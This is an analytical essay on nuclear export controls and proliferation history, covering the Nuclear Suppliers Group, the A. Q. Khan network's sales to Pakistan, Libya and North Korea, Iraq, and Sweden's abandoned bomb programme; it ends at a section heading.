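Commercial rivalry only partly explains why foreign suppliers helped India, which Gheorghe presents as a buyer exploiting a market. Canadian records show that Canada supplied the CIRUS reactor as foreign aid, and the United States was competing with the Soviet Union for influence as well as sales. Gheorghe attributes India's desire for a bomb mainly to China's 1964 test rather than to the equipment, whereas Sagan gives more weight to domestic politics. Foreign suppliers enabled India to produce plutonium much sooner than it could have alone.

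### From the trigger list to dual-use goods

Suppliers had begun to coordinate before the Indian test. In 1970 the United States brought the main ones together in the Zangger Committee, which worked out what the new Non-Proliferation Treaty required of exporters. The committee drew up a "trigger list" of nuclear materials and equipment. Selling anything on the list to a state without nuclear weapons triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards. France, which had not joined the treaty, stayed out of the committee.

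By 1974 France was also one of the sellers that worried Washington most. Besides the reprocessing plant it offered South Korea, it hoped to supply enrichment or reprocessing technology to Iran and Pakistan. West Germany was helping Brazil develop a complete nuclear fuel cycle. In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting in London. France and West Germany came reluctantly, under pressure from both superpowers.

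The London group adopted guidelines in January 1976, and the IAEA published them in 1978. Members agreed to require safeguards on exports of anything on the trigger list, and to hold back from selling enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries that had none. They kept competing to sell reactors because they reasoned that a state without a reprocessing plant could not extract the plutonium from its spent fuel.

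The group then stopped meeting for 13 years. The guidelines stayed in force, but members did not update the list, which omitted ordinary industrial equipment that a weapons programme could also use. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq uncovered a secret nuclear programme that had relied heavily on such imports. Twenty-six governments met in The Hague that March, and in 1992 the group published a second list of these dual-use goods, including certain machine tools, vacuum pumps and high-strength metals.

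Members also agreed to sell trigger-list items only to countries that accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. Under the old rule, a country could let inspectors into an imported reactor but keep them out of one it had built itself.

### How a government decides

Each member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group writes the group's guidelines into its own export law, and its own officials decide each case. The group has no licensing office and is not based on a treaty.

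Suppose a company wants to sell vacuum pumps abroad. It applies to its government for a licence, and officials check the pumps' specifications against the dual-use list. If the pumps are on it, the officials ask who will use them, for what, and whether the buyer's explanation makes sense. They should refuse if they see an unacceptable risk of the pumps reaching a weapons programme or a nuclear plant without safeguards. After a refusal they notify the other members, who have agreed to consult them before selling the same thing to the same customer. If the members share information and act on it, a buyer refused by one country cannot simply go to another.

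Suppliers set stricter conditions for selling a reactor or its fuel. The buyer's government itself must promise peaceful use, accept the safeguards, protect the material from theft and ask permission before passing it on. Suppliers usually refuse to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants.

Every member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group must agree to formal exceptions and changes to the rules, but a government that reads the rules more loosely than the others can still license an ordinary sale. China, which joined in 2004, has supplied nuclear technology to Pakistan even though Pakistan is outside the NPT and does not accept safeguards on all its facilities. Gheorghe therefore overstates the group's power over ordinary sales by writing that a transfer does not take place if even one member objects.

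### Suppliers, buyers and thwarters

Suppliers and buyers are two of the three kinds of actor in Gheorghe's theory. Suppliers want customers, and competition pushes them to offer lower prices, better equipment and looser conditions. Buyers who want a weapon, or want to hedge, play suppliers against one another. She illustrates their advantage with a buyer who has ten possible suppliers and takes bids from four at a time, and so can choose from 210 different groups of four. Real buyers never faced anything like 210 auctions, but each extra seller weakens the others' bargaining position.

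The third group, which she calls thwarters, are the great powers. They want few nuclear states and can limit the number by forcing suppliers into a cartel. Whether they succeed depends on how many great powers there are and how intensely they compete. A single dominant power can discipline suppliers most easily, and two can do it if their rivalry is mild. Several hostile powers will fail, because each suspects the others of using the rules against it and suppliers can find a great power that will let them sell.

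To test this, she identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants from 1939 to 2014. She then divided the years since 1945 into three periods and counted the states that acquired nuclear weapons in each. The last column below gives her counts as rates, since the periods differ in length.

| Period | Great powers | Controls the theory predicts | New nuclear states | New states per decade |
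|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | two, intense rivalry | weak | 7 | 2.3 |
| 1975–90 | two, mild rivalry | strong | 2 | 1.3 |
| 1991–2014 | one | very strong | 1 | 0.4 |

The two states in the middle period are South Africa and Pakistan. Gheorghe dates Pakistan from its first usable weapon, years before its first test. The last newcomer is North Korea. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants also fell sharply after 1975, as she predicts, and the few since 1991 went to countries that already had the technology.

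### Romania

Romania shows how the theory is supposed to work. In March 1967 its prime minister told Soviet leaders that Romania had no plans to build nuclear weapons because it was unable to, and that if it could, "it probably would". The country's ruler, Nicolae Ceaușescu, hedged by trying to buy a complete set of civilian facilities that could later produce plutonium, without starting a dedicated weapons programme.

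In December 1967 the Soviet Union offered Romania a power reactor on condition that it send back the used fuel, which would have prevented Romania from keeping the plutonium. Romania turned instead to Canada, Italy, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. The Canadian terms were so generous that the head of Canada's reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?!" Romania chose Canada, which agreed in 1976 to supply five reactors of a type that yields more plutonium than the Soviet one. Romania had meanwhile signed the NPT, but Ceaușescu told a visitor in 1975 that it would build nuclear weapons if it became able to and decided to, regardless of the treaty.

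To extract plutonium, Romania also needed hot cells, which are shielded chambers where technicians can handle radioactive fuel. It negotiated with an American and a French firm, and in 1978 chose the French one, which charged less and asked for less intrusive inspections. Romania then stopped buying nuclear technology from the West because suppliers were starting to demand inspections of all a customer's nuclear facilities, which Ceaușescu would not accept. In 1985 Romanian scientists used the hot cells to separate some plutonium, but they had no industrial-scale plant and no supplier willing to build one.

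Ceaușescu fell in December 1989, and Romania soon settled for civilian nuclear power. Gheorghe credits the stronger cartel of the 1990s. Ceaușescu's fall explains the decision at least as well, since he was the one who had wanted the option and the group tightened its rules only in the following years. The cartel's influence is easier to see in the 1980s, when Ceaușescu still wanted a way to a bomb and could not buy the next thing he needed for it. Even then, the cartel did not block every sale. France sold the hot cells two years after it had helped to adopt the guidelines.

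### Objections to the theory

Gheorghe's counts match her predictions, but the numbers are small and depend heavily on the first period. The United States built its bomb before there was any nuclear market, and the Soviet Union and Britain also tested before Atoms for Peace. That leaves four states that acquired weapons in the 22 years from 1953 to 1974. At that rate we would expect about three more by 1990, and there were two. A difference of one state is weak evidence that the new cartel had any effect in its first 15 years. The later drop is larger, since one state acquired weapons when we would expect about four, but after 1991 the Cold War had ended and much else had changed too.

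North Korea fits the theory less well than Gheorghe suggests. She treats it as an exception that supports her case, because it had to get enrichment technology from Pakistan, outside the cartel. But North Korea's first test used plutonium from its own reactor, so it became a nuclear state without Pakistani centrifuges.

The number of states that wanted weapons was also falling. Gheorghe counts twelve countries that were hedging, trying to hedge or seeking a weapon between 1975 and 1980. By 2014 only Saudi Arabia was still trying to become a hedger. She thinks many of the twelve would have succeeded without the group. But her study deliberately leaves aside why states want nuclear weapons, so it cannot rule out that they lost interest for other reasons, as the American analysts of 1985 believed. The two explanations overlap, because leaders may lose interest in a weapon once they learn that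 nobody will sell them the means to make it.

According to Kemp's centrifuge history, several industrial countries could already enrich uranium without buying a plant by the time the suppliers organised. The cartel can therefore have made little difference to them. It probably mattered most to countries like Romania, which could operate advanced equipment but struggled to develop it.

The link between great-power rivalry and the cartel looks doubtful too. Gheorghe herself quotes Mark Hibbs, a specialist on the group, who writes that American and Soviet officials ran it together without interruption for the rest of the Cold War. That period included the early 1980s, when relations were again very hostile. If they could cooperate then, intense rivalry does not necessarily ruin a cartel.

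The 2008 exemption for India is a problem for the theory in the opposite way. The group's rules barred nuclear trade with India, which has never joined the NPT. The United States wanted closer relations with India and asked the other members to waive the rule. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland had reservations, but all of them agreed on 6 September, after three days of intense American diplomacy. India repeated its promises not to test again and not to pass on sensitive technology. Suppliers had created the group because of India's bomb, yet it reopened trade with India while India kept its bombs. The United States was then the only superpower and, according to the theory, best placed to enforce the rules, but it used its strength to loosen them.

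The waiver weakened the rule, although it did not create a new nuclear state, since India already had nuclear weapons. Other governments could now see that a country could build nuclear weapons, stay outside the treaty and still get back into the market if it became important enough to Washington.

### The group in 2025 and 2026

Gheorghe ended her study in 2014 because she thought American dominance was ending. She forecast a sharp rise in proliferation as the United States, China and Russia became less able to cooperate. Twelve years later, there are still nine nuclear states. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also still exists. It has 48 member governments, and its chair has passed from South Africa to Argentina.

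The Nuclear Suppliers Group has made little progress on its most divisive question, whether to admit India and Pakistan. Both can export nuclear technology, so a cartel without them is incomplete, but neither has joined the NPT. China will not accept India unless Pakistan can join on the same terms. Hibbs reported in *Arms Control Today* in 2024 that several other important suppliers, in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific, did not want either country admitted yet, including some that supported India in public. Any one of these suppliers can block a new member.

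Saudi Arabia is a harder test, because it is the buyer that Gheorghe expected to benefit from a weaker cartel. It bought a research reactor from Argentina in 2015 and has since invited several countries to compete to supply its power reactors. In 2018 its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow as soon as possible. The United States had earlier persuaded the United Arab Emirates to give up enrichment and reprocessing in return for American cooperation, but Saudi Arabia refused these terms, which American officials call the "gold standard".

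In November 2025 the American and Saudi governments signed a declaration that they had completed negotiations on civil nuclear cooperation. Before major nuclear exports can begin, American law requires a formal agreement, which the president must submit to Congress. Selling reactors under safeguards would break none of the suppliers' rules. Helping Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium would abandon the restraint that the United States has pressed on other sellers since 1975, and Russia, China and France would then have little reason to keep to it. The Emirates might also abandon their promise not to enrich uranium. In 2015, after the nuclear deal let Iran keep centrifuges, they announced that they no longer felt bound by that promise.

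## Pakistan, Libya and Iraq: what buying around the controls achieved

Pakistan and Libya both built their enrichment programmes on centrifuge plans that a Pakistani metallurgist, Abdul Qadeer Khan, stole in the Netherlands in the 1970s. Pakistan could make a nuclear weapon about eleven years after Khan brought the plans home. Libya first discussed a purchase with him in 1984 and had still not enriched any uranium when it gave up in 2003. Suppliers restricted nuclear exports for nearly all of that time, but both countries obtained many restricted goods anyway.

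### Pakistan's first plan

Pakistan's leaders were thinking about the bomb well before India tested one. *Could Anything Be Done To Stop Them?* (Perkovich, 2006) describes a talk on Indian radio in October 1964, days after China's first nuclear test, in which Homi Bhabha said that fifty atomic bombs would cost only $21 million. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, then a minister in Pakistan, heard the talk and concluded that India would build them. The next year he told a British journalist that if India got the bomb, Pakistanis would "eat grass" to get their own, or would buy one.

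In December 1971 Pakistan lost a war with India and with it the eastern half of the country, which became Bangladesh. The next month Bhutto, by then Pakistan's leader, gathered the country's nuclear scientists and asked them for a bomb in three years. Perkovich suspects Bhutto also had a domestic motive, since a bomb under his control would have strengthened him against the army.

His officials first tried to follow India's example by buying a large civilian complex from abroad, including a reprocessing plant, and training their engineers on it. Munir Ahmad Khan, who ran the atomic energy commission, told Perkovich years later that Pakistan meant to use this experience to build a parallel set of plants for weapons. Perkovich thinks Pakistan would also have taken plutonium from the foreign plant if it could have got away with it. A Belgian firm agreed to build a small pilot plant, and France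 negotiated over an industrial one.

After India's nuclear test, France began insisting on safeguards, and Pakistan accepted them in March 1976. The United States opposed the sale even with safeguards. It offered Pakistan 110 attack aircraft to drop the deal and pressed France to pull out. Canada announced that it would stop supplying fuel for Pakistan's power reactor near Karachi. France cancelled the contract in August 1978.

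Supply controls worked best against Pakistan in stopping the sale of the French plant. The plant was large, few countries could build one, and the deal was public, so the United States knew whom to press. It was also lucky that Jacques Chirac, the sale's main supporter in Paris, had resigned as prime minister and that a 1977 coup had made Pakistan a less attractive customer. But by the time France withdrew, Pakistani engineers were already building a secret enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad.

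### A hundred suppliers

Khan had taken a job near Amsterdam in May 1972. A book extract published by Simon & Schuster describes his employer as part of a company that did contract work for the Dutch partner in Urenco, the British, Dutch and German consortium that enriched uranium with centrifuges. The three governments had agreed with the United States in 1960 to keep this technology secret, but Burr points out in *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology* that this did not prevent its theft. After the Indian test, Khan wrote to Bhutto offering to help Pakistan enrich uranium. The two met that December, and Khan returned to Pakistan in January 1976 to lead the work.

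Besides the plans, Khan took a list of 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, suggests that the list may have been worth more than the plans. Pakistan had almost no industry that could make such goods, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2015), an American group that tracks nuclear programmes. Khan would therefore have to buy nearly everything, and he could use the list to find suppliers.

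The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2006) compares export controls to a filter. Officials decide which goods to restrict and how fine to make the mesh, and anything smaller passes through. Until 1992 the suppliers' list left out ordinary industrial goods. Officials would have immediately caught an order for a complete enrichment plant, so Khan bought one in pieces, and many of his vendors were eager to help.

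Buhary Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who became one of Khan's closest associates, later told the Malaysian police that middlemen routed orders through several countries to hide where the parts came from (Inspector General of Police, Malaysia, 2004). Some suppliers, mostly European firms that had dealt with Khan since the 1980s, probably guessed what he wanted the parts for. Others had no idea, because the parts looked like those used in oil drilling or water treatment.

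Khan's role became public in 1979, when the Washington Post named him as the engineer who had left the Netherlands with lists of subcontractors and probably blueprints (Mian 2007, *A review of Nuclear Black Markets*). Pakistan did not have a usable weapon until eight years later.

### Eleven years to a bomb

In 1972 Bhutto asked for a nuclear weapon within three years, but Perkovich dates Pakistan's first rudimentary weapon to 1987. Much of the delay came because Pakistan took six years to get its stolen centrifuge design working. Simpler home-grown designs took an average of two years, according to Kemp, whom Montgomery cites.

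According to Montgomery, Urenco had abandoned the design before Khan stole it, and his copy of the plans contained errors. Pakistani engineers had been working on a simpler centrifuge, and switching to Khan's meant redoing all their plans for enrichment. Poor management made things worse, since the plutonium and enrichment teams fought each other and almost nobody supervised Khan.

The theft may therefore have delayed Pakistan. A simple machine developed in two years would have been ready before the end of the 1970s, and the bomb might also have come earlier. But the two-year average comes largely from countries with better workshops and more engineers, and Pakistan might have been slow with any design. Khan's list of suppliers would have helped whichever machine Pakistan chose.

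Perkovich writes that China eventually gave Pakistan generous assistance with its nuclear programme. Khan's vendors could not provide this kind of help, so we cannot credit the whole result to Pakistan's purchasing.

The United States also stopped trying very hard to keep Pakistan from getting the bomb. It had imposed sanctions in the late 1970s, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, it needed Pakistan's help to drive the Soviet army out. It kept receiving intelligence reports on Pakistan's progress but did not punish Pakistan severely. The Pressler Amendment, a law of the mid-1980s, spared Pakistan from sanctions as long as the president certified every year that it had no nuclear explosive. Perkovich says the Reagan administration encouraged the law to head off something harsher from Congress. The White House kept certifying until 1989, although some officials thought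 this badly distorted the evidence. In 1990, with the Soviet army gone from Afghanistan, President Bush declined to certify, and major sanctions followed three years too late.

Pakistan is therefore a poor test of what export controls can do when the leading power is willing to back them fully. Perkovich doubts that such backing alone would have been enough. He finds it nearly impossible to imagine anyone persuading Pakistan not to match India, though he leaves open whether steady pressure of several kinds over many years might have changed its course. Switching the pressure on and off also did harm. Perkovich believes that the 1990 sanctions destroyed whatever respect Pakistani officials had for nonproliferation rules, and over the next decade Khan's network, built to buy for Pakistan, flourished by selling to others.

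### Libya's purchases

Libya was buying nuclear material and equipment abroad long before it bought anything from Khan. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) gives the fullest account, which its inspectors compiled from Libyan statements, shipping papers and interviews with members of the network. Libya imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger between 1978 and 1981. In 1986 it bought a uranium processing plant from a Japanese company through an intermediary, and assembled part of it but never ran it.

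Around the same time, Libya acquired two boxes of microfiches with designs for four more facilities, one of which would have separated about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year. Inspectors later found some of the engineers who had drawn the designs. They knew the work was secret and the climate at the site was hot and dry, but nobody had told them who the client was. The most sensitive parts of the designs were missing, and Libya built none of the four facilities. Meanwhile, a foreign expert spent about a decade helping Libyan technicians develop a centrifuge, but they still had no working one when he left in 1992.

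Khan made his first offer in January 1984, when he explained to a senior Libyan official what an enrichment programme would require. The official turned him down because he judged that Libya had neither the people nor the industry for it, and nothing in the next two decades disproved that judgement.

His successors were more hopeful. They made a deal with Khan for drawings and parts, some of which arrived in January 1991, but then decided these were not worth what Libya had paid. A United Nations embargo on Libya in 1992 left much of the equipment in storage in Dubai, and some of it went to Iran instead.

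In 1995 Libya went back to Khan's network. Two years later it received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more, and by October 2000 its technicians had successfully tested one. They began connecting others into three groups, the largest of 64 machines, but completed none of the groups. By then Libya had ordered 5,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type, and it later raised the order to 10,000. *AQ Khan Redux?*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, estimates that Khan would have had to buy or make about a million parts to fill the order.

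Besides centrifuges, the network sold Libya a machine workshop, documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon, and about two tonnes of uranium in the gaseous form that centrifuges use. Libya had a thousand times as much uranium of its own, but it needed the gas because it could not do the conversion itself. American officials put the price of the whole package at $100 million or more, according to Arab News' *Libya Paid Qadeer $100m in Nuke Deal* (2004).

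Parts for the advanced centrifuges began to arrive in large quantities in December 2002. None of the shipments included the rotating parts, so Libya could not have assembled any of the 10,000 machines. What happened to the missing parts is unclear. In June 2004 a State Department official told the Arms Control Association that the suppliers might have cheated Libya, that the parts might have gone back to the sender, or that somebody else might have them.

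After Libya gave up its programme, one American official who saw it said that a lot of the equipment was still in its shipping crates (Zawya, 2004). Others were startled by how advanced it was for a country with so little industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kadafi Fulfills Vow to Cede Nuclear Materials*. The IAEA concluded that Libya could neither design nor manufacture the components of a weapon. Its inspectors found no sign that anyone had tried, or that Libya had ever tested a centrifuge with uranium.

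### The BBC China

The IAEA lists 13 countries, from Switzerland to South Korea, where companies or individuals made or shipped the parts for Libya. One supplier, a factory near Kuala Lumpur with about 30 permanent staff, usually made precision parts for cars and the oil industry.

According to the Inspector General of Police, Tahir brought the factory an order worth about 13 million ringgit ($3.4 million) and told its managers that the parts were for oil and gas customers in Dubai. He placed a Swiss consultant there to supervise the work. The consultant took back his drawings whenever a part was finished, saying he was protecting trade secrets, and removed his computer's hard disk when he left. The metal came from a German firm's subsidiary in Singapore and was not on any control list. When the police showed Malaysia's nuclear experts photographs of the finished parts, the experts could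 not say for certain that the parts belonged to a centrifuge.

The police had an interest in clearing a Malaysian company, so we should treat the claim that its managers were innocent with some caution. The experts' difficulty is easier to believe. It is also more important, because a licensing officer who examined one of these shipments with no other information would probably have let it through.

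Montgomery writes that American and British intelligence officers had known since 2000 that Khan was shipping to Libya and had thoroughly infiltrated his network. In August 2003 they received a tip about the Malaysian factory's fourth consignment. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reports that agents watched five containers go aboard a ship in Kuala Lumpur, tracked the ship to Dubai by satellite, and watched Khan's associates move the crates to the German-owned BBC China. Its owners agreed to divert it, and on 4 October officials in the Italian port of Taranto unloaded thousands of centrifuge parts in wooden boxes marked with the factory's logo.

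Even then, some goods got through. Tahir told the Malaysian police that nobody seized the equipment on the same ship from a Turkish supplier for Libya's workshop, and that he sent Libya another shipment two weeks later without trouble.

Libya announced on 19 December that it was giving up its nuclear programme. Even American officials disagree about how much the seizure contributed. In a newspaper report quoted in DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*, one said the Libyans now "saw how much we knew". The Arms Control Association reports that a State Department spokesperson also thought the seizure might have influenced Libya, but that a senior intelligence official said it could not have prompted the decision, because talks had been going on for some time. It also reports that Britain's foreign secretary stressed Libya's wish to end its isolation, while an American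 official hinted that the invasion of Iraq that spring had been a warning.

The talks were already under way before the seizure, so it cannot have started them. It may have made it harder for Libya to hold anything back, since CIA and MI6 officers first visited the country that same month, according to SIPRI's *Libya’s renunciation of nuclear, biological*.

This ended the network. Investigators traced it to Johannesburg, where police found a large piping system built to run 1,000 of Libya's centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. But the three years of watching had a drawback, because Libya received its weapon documents during that time, in late 2001 or early 2002. The IAEA later discovered that members of the network kept much of their sensitive material, including weapon design information, in electronic form. Inspectors could seal Libya's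 papers, but they had no comparable way to find out who else had copies of the files.

### Iraq and the weakness of personal rule

Iraq came much closer to a bomb than Libya, but it did not get one either. Like Libya, it had oil money, but it also had scientists, as the physicist Jeremy Bernstein observes in a review quoted in The Nile's *Unclear Physics*. Iraq's failure suggests that Libya did not fail only because it was a small country that had no idea how to use the machines it bought. The Institute for Science and International Security says that Khan's network tried to sell to Iraq too, although Iraq got much of what it needed by importing industrial equipment itself.

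The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, blames the way Iraq and Libya were governed. She studied both countries' archives and interviewed their scientists for her book *Unclear Physics* (2016). Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi were personalist dictators, who took the important decisions themselves and weakened any institution that might limit them. A ruler who does this becomes safer in office but loses the officials who could tell him whether a complicated project is on track. Supervising the project himself takes far too much of his time, but he cannot trust what he hears if he leaves it to others.

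Saddam weakened the Iraqi state by splitting it into competing fragments, each of which still functioned to some degree. Gaddafi dismantled Libya's institutions in pursuit of what he called a "stateless state", which Braut-Hegghammer considers more damaging. According to a summary of a talk she gave at the VCDNP, a nonproliferation centre in Vienna, nearly every Libyan initiative stalled at once for lack of staff. The Libyan authorities nonetheless believed they were only five years from a bomb.

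The IAEA's findings fit her description of Libya. Libyan officials told inspectors that they had reorganised the nuclear programme several times between 1986 and 2003 and had lost many records in the process. The claim was convenient for Libya, but the unfinished projects are consistent with it.

Braut-Hegghammer's argument only partly explains why Iraq never built a bomb. She writes that the programme was close to a major breakthrough when the 1991 ceasefire stopped it, and she told the Vienna audience that it could have succeeded during the 1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. On that account, weak institutions delayed the Iraqi bomb, perhaps by years, but Saddam's decision to start a war prevented it. If he had wanted the bomb above everything else, he would have waited until he had it before invading.

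The summary of her talk gives two reasons for the failures: the leaders had crippled their states, and neither made the bomb his highest priority. These are hard to separate. Montgomery mentions that Libya may have wanted a nuclear programme partly as something to bargain away, which would explain why nobody hurried to open the crates. Pakistan differed from Libya on both counts. Its leaders were desperate to match India, and after Bhutto began the project, the general who overthrew him in 1977 kept building at Kahuta. Yet Pakistan's programme was also badly run, with feuding teams and a chief engineer who answered to almost no one. A country can evidently survive bad management if it wants the weapon enough and has enough trained people. Libya had few trained people, and Iraq ran out of time to build a bomb.

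### Did the network help its customers?

Montgomery divides the spread of a technology into four stages. In diffusion, a new user gains access to it. In adoption, the user puts it into production or wide use. In integration, the user changes an existing system, such as a weapons programme, to incorporate the technology. In stabilisation, other governments try to contain or reverse the effects. Export controls target diffusion, but a buyer who gets past them may still lack the skills for adoption or the organisation for integration.

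| Stage | Pakistan | Libya | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | stolen plans and a list of suppliers, by 1976 | machines, parts and documents, 1991–2003 | drawings, machinery and advice |
| Adoption | about six years to a working design | one machine tested by 2000 | making its own centrifuges, probably by 2009 |
| Integration | could build a weapon in 1987 | none | added enriched uranium to a plutonium programme |
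| Stabilisation | American pressure lapsed in the 1980s | cargo seized and programme given up in 2003 | foreign governments made poor use of an early warning |

North Korea got more out of the network than Libya did. Khan claimed that Pakistan had helped North Korea with machinery, drawings and advice for at least six years, and that North Korea might have had 3,000 centrifuges running by 2002, according to a Washington Post report cited by the Washington Institute. He had reasons to exaggerate and to implicate his government, but in 2010 the North Koreans showed the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker an enrichment plant and told him it held 2,000 centrifuges. Montgomery writes that they chose the better of Pakistan's two designs and quickly began making the parts themselves, which Libya never managed. The centrifuges have probably enlarged North Korea's arsenal, but its first bomb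 used plutonium.

Montgomery concludes from these cases that the spread of Khan's centrifuges slowed proliferation. Customers who might have developed a simple machine at home bought a difficult one, with no experienced designers to explain it. Because these customers all needed the same parts, intelligence agencies that knew what to look for in one country could look for it in the others. Other governments tightened their export controls in response. He adds that sensitive nuclear technology changed hands at least fourteen times between 1958 and 2002, usually with limited results.

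His evidence is better for some customers than for others. Pakistan set aside a simpler machine, so the stolen plans may well have slowed its programme. Libya had spent about ten years on its own centrifuge without success, and the network's deliveries at least got one machine running. North Korea almost certainly enriched uranium sooner with Khan's help. The claim that dependence on foreign parts made a programme visible is stronger, since it applies to every buyer, including those who gained from the purchase.

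Visibility was useful only if foreign governments interpreted the evidence correctly and were ready to act on it. North Korea ordered aluminium tubes of a telltale size, and Montgomery thinks this intelligence could have helped to restrain its programme if other governments had handled it better. Iraq also ordered aluminium tubes, but they turned out to be for rockets. For most of the 1980s, the United States knew what Pakistan was buying but decided that the war in Afghanistan mattered more. In Libya's case the United States was willing to act, but Libya also wanted a deal. In January 2004, a senior Western security official told the press that Gaddafi's decision to disclose his programme had been very lucky, and wondered what anyone could have done if he had refused.

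## Sweden and Ukraine: two states that gave up the option

By the mid-1960s Sweden had its own uranium, several reactors and a fairly complete idea of how to build a plutonium bomb. Ukraine became independent in 1991 with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its soil. Sweden stopped before it built a weapon, Ukraine sent its warheads to Russia, and both joined the NPT. The two countries are good cases for examining whether a norm changed what governments did, although the United States also pressed both to give up the nuclear option, and both could save money by doing so.

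### A bomb inside a civilian programme

Within weeks of Hiroshima, Sweden's military leaders asked the new National Defence Research Institute (FOA) to report on the atomic bomb. *Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter, 2001) uses the institute's declassified files to reconstruct what followed. FOA would design the weapon, while a state-controlled company, AB Atomenergi, would build reactors to supply both electricity and plutonium. The planners chose reactors that use heavy water and natural uranium because Sweden had plenty of low-grade uranium ore and did not expect to import uranium for weapons. They hoped to buy the heavy water from Norway.

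In 1955 FOA's researchers thought a bomb would need about 6 kilograms of plutonium and weigh only about 100 kilograms. They estimated that a programme making three bombs a year would cost 250 million kronor to set up and 30 million a year to run, and would take eight to ten years. Jonter treats that study as the start of Sweden's latent ability to make nuclear weapons.

In 1958 Swedish planners expected a prototype bomb in 1966, but by 1962 they didn't expect the first weapon until 1972. The schedule slipped because they had tied the military work to the civilian reactors to save money and staff, and the civilian reactors were running late.

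Cost alone would not have stopped Sweden. In 1962 a military study group estimated that an arsenal of 100 tactical weapons, meant for use on or near the battlefield, would cost between 1.1 and 2 billion kronor, depending on the reactor and on whether aircraft, missiles or submarines would carry them. Spread over ten years, this was about 5 per cent of the defence budget. A 1965 estimate was 1.95 billion kronor, then about $380 million. That looks low compared with the CIA's 1963 estimate of what a large programme would spend just to reach its first test. But even if the true cost was twice the Swedish figure, a rich country could have paid it.

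Sweden could have built a nuclear weapon, but it was further from having one than its reputation suggests. Jonter believes that in 1965 it could probably have produced its first weapon within two years of deciding to, which seems optimistic. The military's own estimate that year was five and a half years, and an earlier working party had allowed four years for the reprocessing plant alone, which nobody had started to build. Sweden also lacked enough heavy water free of foreign inspection. In all its years of research, FOA handled only about 0.7 kilograms of plutonium, roughly an eighth of what one bomb required.

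### Erlander puts off the decision

The public argument over Swedish nuclear weapons began in 1954, when the commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, called for them. Sweden belonged to no alliance, and he wanted the weapons mainly to use against an invading force, though also to deter one. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) describes how the proposal divided the governing Social Democrats. The prime minister, Tage Erlander, was in favour at first, but Inga Thorsson, who led the party's women's federation, was firmly against it.

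In February 1956 Erlander asked the party's board to wait. He argued that scientists did not yet know enough and that a Swedish decision to build the bomb could disrupt disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. Both sides in the party could accept a delay, since supporters of the bomb could continue the technical preparations while opponents campaigned. Thorsson and a cabinet minister, Ulla Lindström, walked out before the board agreed to postpone the decision until 1958.

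By July 1958 FOA had drawn up two research programmes, one leading to a weapon and the other studying how to protect Sweden from other countries' weapons. Parliament chose protection, but the two programmes were not very different. The weapon programme called for 395 staff and about 120 million kronor, and the protection programme for 283 staff and 100 million. FOA went on studying weapon designs, and at its request AB Atomenergi worked out detailed costs for a plutonium plant. Jonter concludes that FOA broke the government's limits on a few occasions, and that ministers must have known. In 1962 the government stopped including the ban on such work in its instructions.

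The delay helped the opponents more. Thorsson organised meetings around the country, and churches, trade unions and temperance societies publicly opposed the bomb. In 1958, 21 well-known writers, academics and church leaders signed a petition that grew into a national campaign. Its organisers kept communists out of prominent positions so that nobody could dismiss the campaign as Soviet propaganda. Support for the bomb fell from 40 per cent of Swedes in 1957 to 17 per cent in 1965, while opposition rose from 36 to 69 per cent.

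The armed forces were losing interest too. The army and navy feared that the air force would get most of the nuclear money, and the air force feared that it would have to give up a new fighter aircraft for the bomb. Military planners noticed that the Kennedy administration was giving nuclear weapons a smaller role at the start of a war. In 1965 the commander-in-chief called the decision a political matter and asked only for research funds. The government granted half of what FOA wanted and refused to approve preparations for production. In Jonter's view, this effectively ended the programme in 1966. Sweden signed the NPT in August 1968 and ratified it in January 1970.

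### Cheap fuel from America

The United States also made a Swedish bomb harder to build by selling enriched uranium cheaply. Its price cut in the late 1950s made light-water reactors much less expensive to run than the heavy-water reactors in Sweden's plan, but buyers had to promise not to use the uranium for weapons and to accept inspections. Swedish officials planned to use a reactor called Marviken to make plutonium for weapons, but the civilian programme wanted to run it on American fuel. If it did, the military would need its own reactor, which would be expensive and hard to hide.

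Swedish scientists suspected that the United States had an ulterior motive for the price. In January 1963 Jan Rydberg, a nuclear chemist at FOA, raised this with Glenn Seaborg, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Seaborg denied it and asked whether Sweden was planning to build nuclear weapons. Rydberg said that Sweden had no such programme, but that its protection research would be useful if it ever decided to start one. In 2001 Jonter left the question of American intentions open, but by 2019 he wrote that the United States had cut the price to limit proliferation.

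Sweden also depended on the United States for conventional weapons, including missile technology, and by 1960 American policy was firmly against a Swedish bomb. That year the US National Security Council decided that the United States should be prepared to help if the Soviet bloc attacked only Sweden. Jonter found no evidence that anybody told the Swedish government, but Swedish commanders seem to have sensed the change and believed that American nuclear weapons now protected them. In a Spectator article on reviving the Swedish bomb, Wennstrom writes that the United States promised a guarantee, but Jonter's research does not support this.

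### Rublee's norms and Jonter's mixture of causes

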